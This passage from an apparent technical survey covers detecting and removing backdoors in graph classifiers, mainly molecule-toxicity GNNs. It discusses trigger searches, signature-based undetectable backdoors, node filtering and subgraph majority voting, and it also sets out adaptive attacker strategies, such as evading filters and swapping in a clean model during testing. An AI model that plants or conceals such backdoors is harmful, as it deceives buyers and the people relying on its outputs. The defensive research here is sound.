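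AEVA would be the hardest to adapt to graphs because it depends on blending two images and making tiny changes to the result. Half a bond is not a valid input, and two molecules with different numbers of atoms have no natural average. B3D's mask fits graphs better because an edge, like a pixel in the mask, is either present or absent. DeBackdoor's search requires only a way to make small changes. For a trigger of five atoms, it could add or remove one of the ten possible bonds, or change one atom to another element.

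There are 102.4 million ways to choose the edges and elements of a five-node trigger. An injected trigger must also be attached to the molecule. A single bond between one of the five new nodes and one of the molecule's 16 atoms can go in 80 places, which brings the total to about 8.2 billion possible triggers. Testing each one on 32 molecules would take 262 billion queries. If the attacker can use any number of connecting bonds, there are 2⁸⁰ ways to attach each pattern.

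These totals exaggerate the problem for the simplest attacks. A GNN gives the same answer whatever order its nodes come in, and the 1,024 edge patterns for five nodes include only 34 distinct graphs. The subgraph backdoor attack changes edges but does not change the atoms' elements, so a company could test all 34 patterns on 32 molecules with 1,088 queries, placing each pattern on random atoms as the attacker does. Covering every trigger of three to seven nodes would take just under 40,000 queries, and hard labels would be enough. The number of patterns grows quickly for larger triggers, reaching about 12 million for ten nodes.

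This search takes little effort and is worth running, but its results could be hard to interpret. Rewiring five of a molecule's 16 atoms will disrupt a clean model too. Popovic and colleagues had the same difficulty with handwritten digits. Their patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels on a 28-by-28 image were large enough to redraw the digit, so their search could find a "trigger" that worked on almost every image even in a clean model. A patch of that size covers about 13% of the image, while the five rewired atoms make up 31% of the molecule. Pixels and atoms are not directly comparable, but large triggers probably cause the same problem in molecules.

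Triggers that vary from graph to graph, as in GTA, are also hard to search for because there may be no single pattern to find. Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on a similar image attack, LIRA, which trains a network to produce different, nearly invisible noise for each image, much as GTA trains one to produce subgraphs. They still searched for one fixed noise pattern, and on CIFAR-10 the best pattern had an average cASR of 75% in backdoored models and 16% in clean ones. The backdoor training had apparently made the models sensitive to other noise too. GTA may have a similar side effect, so a search for a fixed pattern might also detect it. However, 75% is below DeBackdoor's usual threshold of 95%, and a company without clean models for comparison would not know how far to lower the threshold.

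Many graph classifiers have only two classes, and the last step of AEVA fails on them. AEVA looks for an outlier by measuring how far each class's total is from the median, relative to the typical distance. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the totals, so both are equally far from it and always get an anomaly score of 0.67. The threshold is 4, so AEVA can never flag a two-class model, such as one that answers "toxic" or "not toxic". B3D adds a rule that flags a class if its patch is smaller than a quarter of the median. With two classes, that rule can flag one only if the other's patch is more than seven times as large.

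All these tests also assume the company is querying the same model its customers will get. A supplier who hosts the model could notice hundreds of thousands of similar queries and answer them from a clean copy, or switch models after the test.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

A supplier who does neither could still defeat every practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this using digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. It is computationally infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message without the secret key.

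The supplier first trains an ordinary model f, then builds a second model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. The second model checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid, the model returns the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it returns f's answer. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an input with the secret key and writes the result into the signature part. If the signature part is, say, the last few digits of some numerical features, the change is hardly noticeable.

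If a buyer could query both a clean model and its backdoored version and find an input on which they disagree, the buyer would have forged a signature without the secret key, because the models disagree only when the input contains a valid signature. Finding such an input is therefore infeasible if forgery is infeasible. B3D, AEVA and DeBackdoor would all fail, as would any better search that runs in a realistic time. Real buyers are at a further disadvantage because they don't have the clean model for comparison.

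The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist. Nobody has proved this, but much of the internet's security depends on it. The attacker must also control the model, because adding poisoned graphs to a public data set is very unlikely to make ordinary training produce a signature check.

The backdoor is also hard to share. A customer who has seen several signed inputs still cannot sign a new one, so the attacker can sell access one molecule at a time. In a subgraph backdoor attack, by contrast, anyone who learned the fixed pattern could use it indefinitely.

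The result applies to graph classifiers that a supplier hosts, because the supplier can run any code behind the query interface. The code could put the nodes into a standard order, check for a signature and pass the graph to an ordinary GNN. Hiding such a check in a file of GNN weights is a different problem, because the signature argument covers only buyers who cannot look inside the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the complete model, but they do so for certain networks with random features, and those results do not automatically carry over to GNNs.

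Small molecules are also protected by having little room for a digital signature. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures. Choosing one of the 102.4 million five-node triggers encodes less than 27 bits, and a buyer could in principle try them all. Even the whole 16-atom molecule, with any set of bonds and ten possible elements for each atom, can encode only about 173 bits. An attacker could use a shorter code and might well escape detection in practice, but the theorem would not guarantee it. A transaction graph has far more room. The last eight bits of 64 numerical features, such as amounts and times, would hold a full Ed25519 signature.

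The theorem rules out a test that certifies any supplied model as free of backdoors. Known graph attacks such as the subgraph backdoor attack, GTA and Motif-Backdoor have no signature check, so a good search may still find them. A company that runs DeBackdoor and finds nothing has learned that the model probably lacks the kinds of trigger it searched for.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

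A signature backdoor is hard to find but easy to break, because changing one bit of the message or the signature normally makes the check fail. The company can use this weakness without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender with only query access can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor, provided that the true answers follow a known kind of mathematical rule. The defender queries the model on random inputs and uses the outputs to work out the answer for the suspicious input, without ever querying the model on that input.

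The simplest case is a rule that takes a string of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. To classify a string x, the defender picks a random string r and combines the two into x ⊕ r, which flips each bit of x wherever r has a 1. For a rule g of this kind,

$$g(x) = g(x \oplus r) \oplus g(r)$$

where ⊕ between two answers gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The defender sends x ⊕ r and r to the model and combines the two answers. Each string on its own is completely random, even if x contains a trigger, so the attacker has no control over what the model sees.

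If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, both answers are correct at least 98% of the time for every x. If the defender repeats this with 15 random strings and takes the majority answer, which requires 30 queries in total, the chance of a wrong result is below one in a billion. The acceptance test would establish the 1% error rate that this method needs if the model answered correctly on 300 random strings, although the test cannot detect the backdoor.

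Toxicity almost certainly doesn't follow a rule like this. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the approach to other functions, including cases where the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, but nobody has shown that the class of a molecule fits any of these cases. Combining a molecule with a random graph would also produce a graph unlike any molecule, and the model's answer on it would mean little. A defence for graphs needs a different way to disturb the input that breaks the trigger but leaves enough of the molecule for the model to classify. Deleting some of the molecule's nodes is the obvious candidate, but the company then has to decide which ones.

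## Filtering each incoming graph

A trigger often fits badly with the graph around it, so a filter can look for nodes that differ from the rest and delete them. This filter runs before the graph reaches the model and needs no queries. Other filters either send altered copies of the graph to the model and compare the outputs, or rebuild the graph to resemble ordinary data.

### Clustering the nodes

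GraphProt starts with a clustering filter. It splits the graph's nodes into two groups by their edges, then splits all the nodes again by their features, and treats the smaller group in each split as suspect. The reasoning is that a trigger makes up only a small part of the graph. According to the paper's text, the filter then deletes the nodes that are in both suspect groups.

For the edges, Yang and colleagues use spectral clustering. In its usual form, this method looks for a split that cuts few edges without leaving either side very small. If P and Q are the two sides, it approximately minimises

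$$\text{Ncut}(P,Q) = \frac{\text{cut}(P,Q)}{\text{vol}(P)} + \frac{\text{cut}(P,Q)}{\text{vol}(Q)}$$

where cut(P, Q) is the number of edges between the sides and vol(P) is the sum, over the nodes in P, of how many edges each one has. Checking every split would take too long. The method instead uses the adjacency matrix to give each node a number, so that neighbours get similar numbers, and then groups nodes whose numbers are close.

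The filter fits a Gaussian mixture to the node features. It treats each node's features as a point and assumes that the points come from two bell-shaped clusters. It starts with a rough estimate of each cluster's centre and spread, calculates which cluster each node probably belongs to, and uses the result to update the estimate. It repeats the last two steps until the values settle.

Pyrene, whose 16 carbon atoms form four fused rings with 19 bonds, is an easy case. Suppose an attacker adds five chlorine nodes, all joined to one another, and attaches one of them to the pyrene by a single edge. No real molecule looks like this, but the service accepts any graph. Cutting that edge gives a score of 1/21 + 1/39, or about 0.07. Any other split cuts at least two edges and scores at least 0.13, so spectral clustering should separate the five new nodes from the 16 atoms. The Gaussian mixture should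 do the same, because the new nodes are all chlorine and the others are all carbon. If both do, the two suspect groups are identical and the filter returns the original pyrene.

The filter does much worse on 3,3′-dichlorobenzidine, a pigment ingredient and suspected carcinogen. It also has 16 atoms, not counting hydrogen, but they form two halves joined by one bond. Each half is a ring of six carbons with one nitrogen and one chlorine attached. The attacker adds a ring of five carbon nodes and joins each of them to a different atom in the left half. Cutting the bond between the halves scores 0.09, while cutting the five edges that attach the trigger scores 0.46. Spectral clustering therefore puts the eight atoms of the right half in the smaller group. The Gaussian mixture will probably separate the 17 carbons from the four other atoms. The two smaller groups overlap in one nitrogen and one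 chlorine, both part of the real molecule.

The filter deletes those two atoms and keeps the whole trigger, so the trigger's share of the graph rises from 24% to 26%. The deleted nitrogen belongs to one of the molecule's two amine groups, which chemists associate with the toxicity of such compounds. This kind of mistake is probably common, because most atoms in an organic molecule are carbon and the rarer ones often determine what the molecule does.

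The paper's equation describes a different filter, which applies a single clustering function and deletes the smaller of the two groups, with no overlap. The algorithm in *Defense-as-a-Service* does the same, although the text of both versions describes the overlap. On dichlorobenzidine, this filter would delete all four non-carbon atoms with the Gaussian mixture. With spectral clustering, it would delete the entire right half, and the trigger would make up 38% of the remaining graph.

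The choice of rule also affects clean graphs. The equation always deletes something, so an ordinary pyrene molecule could lose up to half its atoms. The overlap can be empty, so that rule leaves more clean graphs intact, but it misses a trigger that stands out in only one of the two splits. A company that implements GraphProt should test both rules on its own clean molecules.

It is also unclear how much the filter contributes to GraphProt's results, because Yang and colleagues report no test with the filter switched off. They did vary the trigger's size and shape, the number of subgraphs, and the share of nodes and features in each subgraph.

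### A filter that also retrains the model

*Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) presents BloGBaD, an earlier method from some of the same researchers. BloGBaD uses a Gaussian mixture to identify suspect nodes in the incoming graph, then filters out their trigger features. It then fine-tunes the model with a loss that includes a penalty for the poisoned features.

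The abstract presents BloGBaD as a black-box defence because it needs neither the model's parameters nor the training data. The GraphProt paper classes it as a method that uses details of the model's structure. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a defender might be able to fine-tune a model without knowing its original weights. But a buyer with only query access cannot carry out the second phase.

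BloGBaD as a whole is not strictly black-box, because even a supplier that offers fine-tuning as a service would have to accept BloGBaD's special loss function as well as the buyer's data. Its filter could be used alone, but would then be much like the feature half of GraphProt's filter.

### Disturbing the graph and watching the answer

A clustering filter does not use the model, so it cannot detect whether an unusual group of nodes affects the answer. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers, tests for this effect by overlaying the incoming image on several clean images and sending each blend to the model. With an ordinary image, the answers vary because each blend contains evidence for different classes. If the image carries a trigger, the model tends to return the target class for every blend.

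STRIP measures this variation as entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{j,c}\,\log_2 p_{j,c}$$

N is the number of blends and $p_{j,c}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class c for blend j. A low value is suspicious because it means that the model is confident about nearly every blend. The defender sets the threshold using clean images, for example so that 1% of them fall below it. With hard labels, the entropy of each answer is always zero, but the defender can count how often the class changes instead.

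Molecules have no pixels to blend, but the company could put two molecules side by side in one graph, since a graph need not be connected. No messages would pass between them, so in an ordinary GNN each node's vector would stay the same. If the readout adds up the node vectors, the pooled vector for the pair is the sum of the two molecules' pooled vectors.

To test a molecule that the model calls "not toxic", the company could pair it with each of 20 known toxic ones. If the model calls nearly every pair "not toxic", a trigger may be overriding the evidence. This version of STRIP appears to be untested, and it could fail if the readout averages the node vectors. A 16-atom partner would then reduce the trigger's share from 5 of 21 nodes to 5 of 37, which may be too small to control the answer.

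Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted STRIP to models that forecast time series such as traffic and weather, but it detected triggered inputs poorly. They tested it on three data sets with two attacks each. Its AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, was between 0.477 and 0.518 in five of the six cases. In the sixth it was 0.300, so STRIP usually rated clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones. It also took 278 seconds to process 200 inputs from the traffic data, compared with 2.5 seconds for the model alone.

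Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor detection to dilution. The attacker alters only some of the series that the model reads, 30% in the standard setting, and the unaltered series obscure the trigger's effect. A large graph could obscure a small trigger in the same way. However, a forecast is a set of numbers, so STRIP's entropy has no direct equivalent there, whereas a graph classifier returns a class, as an image classifier does. STRIP may still work on graphs, but its results on images are not enough to show that it will.

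*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RIGBD, a defence for models that classify single nodes in a large graph, such as papers in a citation network. The attacker links a trigger to a node, so cutting the link should stop the attack. RIGBD tries to disconnect the trigger and flags answers that change, unlike STRIP, which leaves the trigger whole and flags answers that stay the same.

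They first tried cutting one edge at a time. This exposed triggers attached by a single edge, but it mostly failed when there were two, presumably because either edge was enough to keep the backdoor working. RIGBD instead removes each edge with a probability of 50%, repeats this 20 times in the main tests, and adds up the changes in the model's output for each node v:

$$s(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} \text{KL}\big(p(v),\, p_k(v)\big)$$

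Here p(v) is the set of class probabilities in the full graph, $p_k(v)$ is the same set after the k-th round of cuts, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A trigger attached by two edges has a 25% chance of losing both in any given round, so the chance that this happens at least once in 20 rounds is 99.7%.

Clean nodes with few neighbours might also score highly, because each cut removes a large part of the evidence used to classify them. Zhang and colleagues checked this with ten rounds of cuts. In Cora, clean nodes with one to three neighbours averaged between 0.51 and 0.66, compared with 12.70 for triggered nodes. The gap was narrower in Wisconsin, a network of web pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. Clean nodes with two neighbours averaged 1.94 there, and triggered nodes averaged 6.08. Atoms also have few neighbours, often of a different element, so molecules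 may well resemble Wisconsin more than Cora.

### What a buyer can use from RIGBD

As published, RIGBD is for a defender who trains the model and has the poisoned training graph. The defender trains a first model on this graph, using a form of message passing that leaves out each node's own features. This keeps a clean node's expected vector the same when edges are dropped at random. To identify the poisoned nodes, RIGBD ranks the training nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target class. It goes down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats the nodes above that point as poisoned.

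The defender then trains a new model to be less confident in the target class for those nodes. This step provides much of the protection. In one test with only two rounds and 10% of edges removed, RIGBD found just 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, yet the new model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.86%. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the nodes they had found and trained a model normally, the ASR was about 80%. A buyer who can't retrain the model should not expect RIGBD's published results.

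If the model returns only hard labels, the buyer can still alter copies of a graph and check whether the predicted class changes. The share of copies that receive a different class can replace the KL score, and the buyer can set the threshold using clean graphs.

Cutting edges is less suitable for graph classification than for node classification, where a trigger with no path to the target node cannot affect it. Deleting nodes is a better test for a graph classifier because the readout includes every node, so a detached trigger still contributes to the output.

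For the 21-node molecule, the company could test the model on copies that each lack one node, which takes 22 queries including one for the full graph. If the backdoor needs all five trigger nodes, the answer should change from "not toxic" to "toxic" whenever one of them is missing. Five neighbouring nodes that each have this effect would be strong grounds for suspicion.

If the backdoor still works with one node missing, deleting single nodes will not expose it, and the company has to delete several at once. Suppose the backdoor fails only when two or fewer trigger nodes remain. Deleting ten of the 21 nodes at random disables it in 45% of copies, but also removes an average of 7.6 of the molecule's 16 atoms. Removing that many atoms could change the answer for a clean molecule too.

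Deleting one atom can change the model's prediction for a clean molecule from "toxic" to "not toxic" if the molecule's toxicity depends on that atom. The direction of the change offers some help, because losing an atom should less often make a harmless molecule look toxic, though it can if the atom was part of a group that made the rest of the molecule safer. The company would have to measure how often predictions for clean molecules change in each direction before setting a threshold.

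### Rebuilding the graph with a diffusion model

Deleting nodes risks losing evidence the model needs. Purification instead tries to replace unusual parts of the graph with ordinary ones. GRACED does this with a diffusion model, a type of model best known for generating images.

A defender can use a diffusion model to purify incoming graphs. To train it, the defender corrupts clean graphs in many small steps, changing some edges and node features at random until little of the original is left. A neural network learns to reverse the process by predicting the clean graph from a corrupted one. To purify an incoming graph, the defender adds a limited amount of noise and then uses the network to remove it. The noise should damage the trigger, and the network should replace the damaged parts with structures common in its training data. The supplied model then classifies the purified graph, so this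 approach needs only hard-label access.

It is hard to choose how much noise to add. If the noise redraws 10% of all pairs of nodes, it still has a 35% chance of missing all ten pairs in a five-node trigger. Redrawing 30% reduces that chance to about 3%, but the network then has to predict roughly five of dichlorobenzidine's 17 bonds. Noise in the node features is just as risky. If it hides the nitrogen of an amine group, the network could plausibly fill in carbon, and the purified molecule might no longer be toxic.

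The training graphs must come from the same domain as the incoming ones, because a network trained on social graphs cannot recognise a normal molecule. The company probably needs far more graphs than the few dozen that are enough for some backdoor tests, but they do not need class labels. Public molecules might supply the rest, but if someone has poisoned them, the network could learn to treat the trigger as normal. Graphs from the model's supplier carry the same risk.

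GRACED was also designed to counter adversarial changes, which a little noise may be enough to disrupt, whereas a backdoor may still respond to a damaged trigger. Injected triggers pose another problem because diffusion models for graphs commonly keep the number of nodes fixed. The purified molecule would still have 21 nodes, including five ordinary-looking atoms that were not in the original.

A company with enough clean graphs could also use them only to detect triggers. Zhang and colleagues tested such a filter, called OD, for node classification. OD trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph and reconstructs it, and removes the nodes the autoencoder reconstructs badly. This avoids rewriting the rest of the graph, but it depends just as much on the trigger looking unusual.

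### When the filters fail

An attacker who knows about these filters can make the trigger look normal. Yang and colleagues wrote in their preprint that triggers typically have distinctive node features, which help the model learn them. In the published version they are more cautious, saying only that some anomalous nodes stand out and that the filter is not meant to remove them all.

DPGBA, an attack on node classifiers, trains its triggers to resemble ordinary nodes, and at least 90% of its attacks still succeeded against OD. A diffusion model has a similar weakness because it tends to leave normal-looking structures in place. Tests that disturb the graph are less vulnerable because they measure the trigger's effect on the model's prediction instead of the trigger's appearance.

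Large triggers cause a different failure, because GraphProt's filter relies on the trigger being in the smaller group. If an in-graph trigger alters nine of a molecule's 16 atoms and both clusterings separate it perfectly, the filter deletes the seven unaltered atoms and passes the trigger to the model. An injected trigger adds nodes to the graph, so it would need 17 to outnumber the 16 atoms. An attacker who can choose the molecule could start with a smaller one, such as a four-atom molecule, where five new nodes would be enough.

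Yang and colleagues saw the attack success rate rise sharply when the trigger reached about eight nodes, roughly half the size of an average AIDS molecule. The filter may partly explain this rise, but GraphProt's later steps also get harder as the trigger grows, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Some graphs also have no useful features to cluster. COLLAB, one of GraphProt's test data sets, contains collaboration networks between researchers, and its nodes have no features. Developers often substitute each node's number of neighbours. The Gaussian mixture then uses only information about edges, as spectral clustering does, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that a group of nodes is suspicious.

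Features can mislead a filter even when they are informative. Prune, another filter that Zhang and colleagues tested, removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. This makes sense in a citation network, where papers tend to cite others on the same subject. In a molecule whose only features are the atoms' elements, two atoms' features are either identical or completely different. Prune would cut every bond between carbon and nitrogen, including those that attach dichlorobenzidine's amine groups, but leave an all-carbon trigger attached to the carbon ring.

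## Answering by majority vote over sampled subgraphs

A filter works only if the trigger stands out, and a trigger made of ordinary carbon atoms may not stand out. GraphProt's next step does not need to locate the trigger. It samples several small subgraphs from the filtered graph, sends each one to the model, and returns the most common answer. Most subgraphs of an attacked graph should contain too little of the trigger to activate the backdoor.

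### The procedure

Let n be the number of nodes left after filtering, K the number of subgraphs and p the share of nodes in each. Yang and colleagues use K = 5 and p = 0.2 by default.

1. Choose a set of nodes with one of the three samplers described below.
2. Build a subgraph from those nodes, their features and every edge that joins two of them.
3. Send the subgraph to the model and record the predicted class.
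4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are K answers.
5. Return the class with the most votes. If classes tie, return the one with the lowest number.

In symbols, if $G_k$ is the k-th subgraph and f is the supplied model, the answer is

$$g(G) = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[f(G_k) = y\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the model assigns class y to the subgraph and 0 otherwise.

The random sampler, GraphProt-R, picks ⌊pn⌋ nodes, with every node equally likely. (The half-brackets mean rounding down.)

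The topology sampler, GraphProt-T, uses spectral clustering to divide the nodes into ⌊n/K⌋ clusters, then picks one node at random from each, which spreads each sample over different parts of the graph. It clusters the nodes once and uses the same clusters for all K subgraphs.

The topology-feature sampler, GraphProt-TF, starts the same way as T. For each subgraph, it then keeps a random 80% of the feature dimensions, rounding up, and sets the rest to zero for every node. If an atom's element is recorded by ten features, one per element, TF keeps eight of them. On average, one subgraph in five loses the feature for carbon, which leaves all its carbon atoms with only zeros as features.

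Five votes between two classes cannot tie, but with three classes they can split two, two and one. The tie rule then favours an attacker whose target is the lower-numbered of the tied classes. A business could instead break ties by choosing the safer answer, such as "toxic".

Anyone who implements GraphProt from the papers will have to correct some details. The formula for R should multiply p by the size of the filtered graph, but the printed version uses the size of the subgraph, which is the number it is meant to calculate. The pseudocode for TF in *Defense-as-a-Service* never empties the list of chosen nodes between subgraphs, so each subgraph would also contain the nodes of all the earlier ones.

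Rounding down also causes problems. With p = 0.2, R picks no nodes from a graph with four or fewer, and T makes no clusters when K is larger than n. Yang and colleagues report tests with K as high as 22 on AIDS molecules, which average fewer than 16 atoms, so their software presumably handles this case differently.

### How often the trigger wins the vote

If the filter removes nothing from the 21-node molecule, all 16 atoms and five trigger nodes remain. R draws four nodes for each subgraph, so no subgraph can contain the whole trigger. There are 5,985 possible samples.

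| Trigger nodes in the sample | Number of samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,820 | 30.4% |
| 1 | 2,800 | 46.8% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 20.1% |
| 3 | 160 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1% |

About 70% of samples contain at least one trigger node, and about 23% contain two or more. The attacker needs three of the five votes. If q is the probability that one subgraph sets off the backdoor, the attacker wins with probability

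$$P = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, q^{j} (1-q)^{5-j}$$

If one trigger node is enough to set off the backdoor, q is 0.696 and the attacker wins about 83% of the time. If it takes two, q is 0.228 and the attacker wins about 8% of the time. If it takes three, the attacker wins 0.02% of the time.

These figures come from counting the possible samples, not from the GraphProt paper. They hold if each sample has four different nodes, the backdoor always works once enough of the trigger is present, and the model otherwise votes for the right class. Results are similar for an in-graph trigger, where R draws three of 16 nodes and the attacker wins about 7% of the time if two trigger nodes are enough and 84% if one is.

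The defence therefore depends on how much of its trigger the backdoor needs. One node was probably not enough for GTA. When Yang and colleagues used R with a standard type of GNN, GTA's ASR on AIDS molecules fell to 19.5%, far below 84%, although the filter may have contributed.

Other backdoors respond to patterns quite unlike the ones used in training. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. On MUTAG, a set of small molecules, malicious participants trained with triggers averaging 3.5 nodes and 2.3 edges. The test trigger, which joined all its nodes to one another, did not appear in training, yet the model assigned 95% of the test graphs to the target class. That figure overstates the attack's success because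 it includes graphs that already belonged to the class, but the backdoor clearly did not need an exact match.

A dishonest supplier who expects a vote could cut triggered molecules into four-node samples during training and label every sample that contains a trigger node with the target class. The model might then learn to react to a single trigger node, provided that the node looks different from an ordinary atom. A lone carbon atom from the trigger would not stand out. An unusual feature value would make the node recognisable, but it would also give the feature filter its best chance of catching the trigger.

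If the trigger has ordinary features, the backdoor has to respond to its shape, which takes more nodes. For example, three carbon atoms joined in a triangle are uncommon in molecules, but a sample must include all three to show the triangle. The filter and the vote therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how well GraphProt resists adaptive attacks, and offer a certificate for R as a partial answer.

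### Choosing p and K

A larger p leaves more of the molecule in each subgraph, but also more of the trigger. The next table repeats the calculation for the 21-node molecule with five votes.

| p | Nodes per subgraph | Average number from the original molecule | Attacker wins if one trigger node is enough | If two are needed | If three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.5 | 37% | 0.1% | 0% |
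| 0.2 | 4 | 3.0 | 83% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 4.6 | 97% | 41% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6.1 | over 99% | 77% | 12% |

Against a backdoor that needs two nodes, p = 0.2 works fairly well, but p = 0.3 hardly works. If one node is enough, even p = 0.1 is a weak defence. A model also can't be expected to recognise a toxic molecule from one or two of its atoms, so no value of p makes the vote effective against a backdoor that needs very little of its trigger.

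With R, by contrast, K changes the number of votes but not the size of the subgraphs. More votes make the likelier outcome more certain. With 21 votes instead of five, the attacker's chance of success falls from 8% to 0.3% if two nodes are needed, but rises from 83% to 97% if one is enough. A larger K therefore helps when fewer than half of the subgraphs set off the backdoor, and otherwise weakens the defence. It also requires more queries.

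In T and TF, K sets the size of the subgraphs as well as the number of votes, because each subgraph has about n/K nodes. For the 21-node molecule, K = 5 gives four nodes per subgraph, K = 7 gives three, K = 10 gives two, and any K from 11 to 21 gives one. A business that raises K to get a steadier vote may therefore leave the model almost nothing to classify. It could avoid this by making ⌊pn⌋ clusters, so that p controls the size and K only the number of votes. With GraphProt's defaults of p = 0.2 and K = 5, the subgraphs would stay the same, because pn equals n/K.

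### When the clusters depend on the trigger

Spreading the sample over clusters can help against a compact trigger. If the trigger is five chlorine nodes attached to pyrene by a single edge, spectral clustering into four groups should put the chlorine nodes in one cluster and split pyrene's atoms among the other three. T then picks exactly one trigger node for every subgraph, so a backdoor that needs two never works, whereas under R it would win 8% of the votes. However, a backdoor that needs only one trigger node wins every vote under T.

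TF improves on this only slightly. If the backdoor relies on the chlorine feature, TF erases that feature in one of the five subgraphs on average, so the attacker still wins at least three votes 94% of the time.

The attacker can also shape the clusters. Suppose the molecule is dichlorobenzidine, whose two halves are joined by a single bond, and the trigger is a pair of nodes and a separate group of three, neither joined to the molecule. Cutting only that bond leaves four clusters that are easy to find: the pair, the group of three, and the two halves of the molecule. Every subgraph then contains two trigger nodes and two atoms. If the trigger nodes have distinctive features and two of them are enough to activate the backdoor, the attacker wins every vote.

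In their work on federated learning, Yang and colleagues warn that the rule for dividing a graph should not depend on its edges or features, because an attacker might work out how the rule responds to them. Their defence runs each node's index through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random, and uses that number to assign the node's features to one of several groups. It assigns each edge in the same way, using the indexes of its two ends. Each subgraph keeps all the nodes but only one group's features and one group's edges, and sets the other nodes' features to zero.

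The groups do not overlap, which limits how many votes a trigger can affect. A business could apply the same idea to GraphProt-R by randomly splitting the 21 nodes into five groups of four or five. At most two of those groups can contain two or more of the five trigger nodes, so a backdoor that needs two nodes in a group can never win three votes. But if one node is enough, the attacker's chance of success rises from 83% to 96%, because the trigger nodes usually land in at least three groups. A split also uses every node once, while five independent samples miss about a third of them.

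Splitting edges into groups is less suited to defending against injected nodes, because one new node can bring many edges and so reach many groups. According to *AGNNCert* (2025), an earlier voting method called GNNCert, which divides either the edges or the node features, cannot defend against node injection.

### Whether the model can classify fragments

All these calculations rely on GraphProt's assumption that a clean subgraph contains enough information for the model to give the right answer. Yang and colleagues do not retrain the model on subgraphs, so a model trained on whole molecules has to classify pieces unlike anything in its training data.

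The sampled subgraphs have very few edges. An edge survives only if the sample includes both of its ends, which happens with probability s(s − 1)/(n(n − 1)) for a sample of s of the graph's n nodes. When three of 16 atoms are sampled, this probability is 2.5%. Clean dichlorobenzidine has 17 bonds, so a subgraph keeps 0.4 of a bond on average, and 62% of possible samples have no bonds. In those samples, the atoms have no neighbours to exchange messages with, so the model's prediction depends mostly on which elements are present.

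For some data sets, what remains after sampling may be enough to classify the graph. GraphProt's reported accuracy losses are modest, which suggests that features provide much of the evidence or that the graphs have more edges than the classifier needs. COLLAB's collaboration networks average about 73 nodes, with roughly half of all pairs joined. A sample of 14 nodes from such a network still has around 46 edges.

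Majority voting works less well for a class that depends on a small part of the molecule, as toxicity often does. Dichlorobenzidine has two amine groups, each a single nitrogen if hydrogen is ignored. Suppose the model votes "toxic" whenever a sample contains a nitrogen, bonded or not. That happens in 35% of samples, so "toxic" wins a five-vote majority only 24% of the time. If the nitrogen must also be bonded to its ring in the sample, only 5% of samples qualify, and "toxic" wins about one in 900 five-vote majorities. Random sampling suppresses a small toxic group for the same reason that it suppresses a small trigger.

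Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption directly with an earlier kind of vote. They kept all the nodes, chose 10% of the node pairs at random, and removed any edge between the other pairs. They repeated this 100 times for each graph and took the majority answer. On their Twitter data, where the task is to identify fake users, the results depended heavily on how they had trained the model.

| Training | Accuracy of a clean model with the vote | Accuracy of a backdoored model with the vote | ASR with the vote |
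|---|---|---|---|
| On whole graphs | 48% | 43% | 97% |
| On subsampled graphs | 71% | 69% | 35% |

Without the vote, the backdoored model's ASR was 82%. Adding the vote to a model trained on whole graphs therefore made the attack more successful, and the clean model did no better than chance on two classes of almost equal size. The model probably assigned most of the sampled subgraphs to the target class, whether or not any of the trigger remained.

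With nine in ten of its edges removed, an average Twitter graph would still have had about 100 edges, far more than a three-atom sample has. But the comparison is not entirely fair to GraphProt, because Zhang and colleagues used each node's number of neighbours as its only feature. Removing so many edges changes that number drastically, whereas an atom's element stays the same when its neighbours are removed. Their result is still a strong reason for a buyer to test a model on fragments before relying on a vote.

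Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by training on subsampled graphs, but a buyer would have to ask the supplier to do this. An honest supplier might agree, whereas a dishonest one would learn from the request which defence the buyer planned to use and could train the backdoor on subsampled graphs too.

The buyer can at least measure the problem by running the vote on its own clean molecules and recording the accuracy for each class. A model given too little evidence may default to one class. If that class is "not toxic", the vote will pass toxic molecules even without a trigger. If it is "toxic", the ASR will look excellent because the model almost never returns the target class, even for molecules that belong to it. Overall accuracy can hide either failure when one class is much larger than the other.

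### Randomly changing the edges instead

Randomized smoothing also takes a majority vote over altered copies of a graph, but in its basic form it adds edges as well as removing them. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, write a graph's structure as a string of bits a, with one bit for each pair of nodes, set to 1 if an edge joins them. For each copy, the method keeps every bit with probability β and flips it with probability 1 − β. A flip removes an existing edge or adds a missing one. The smoothed answer is

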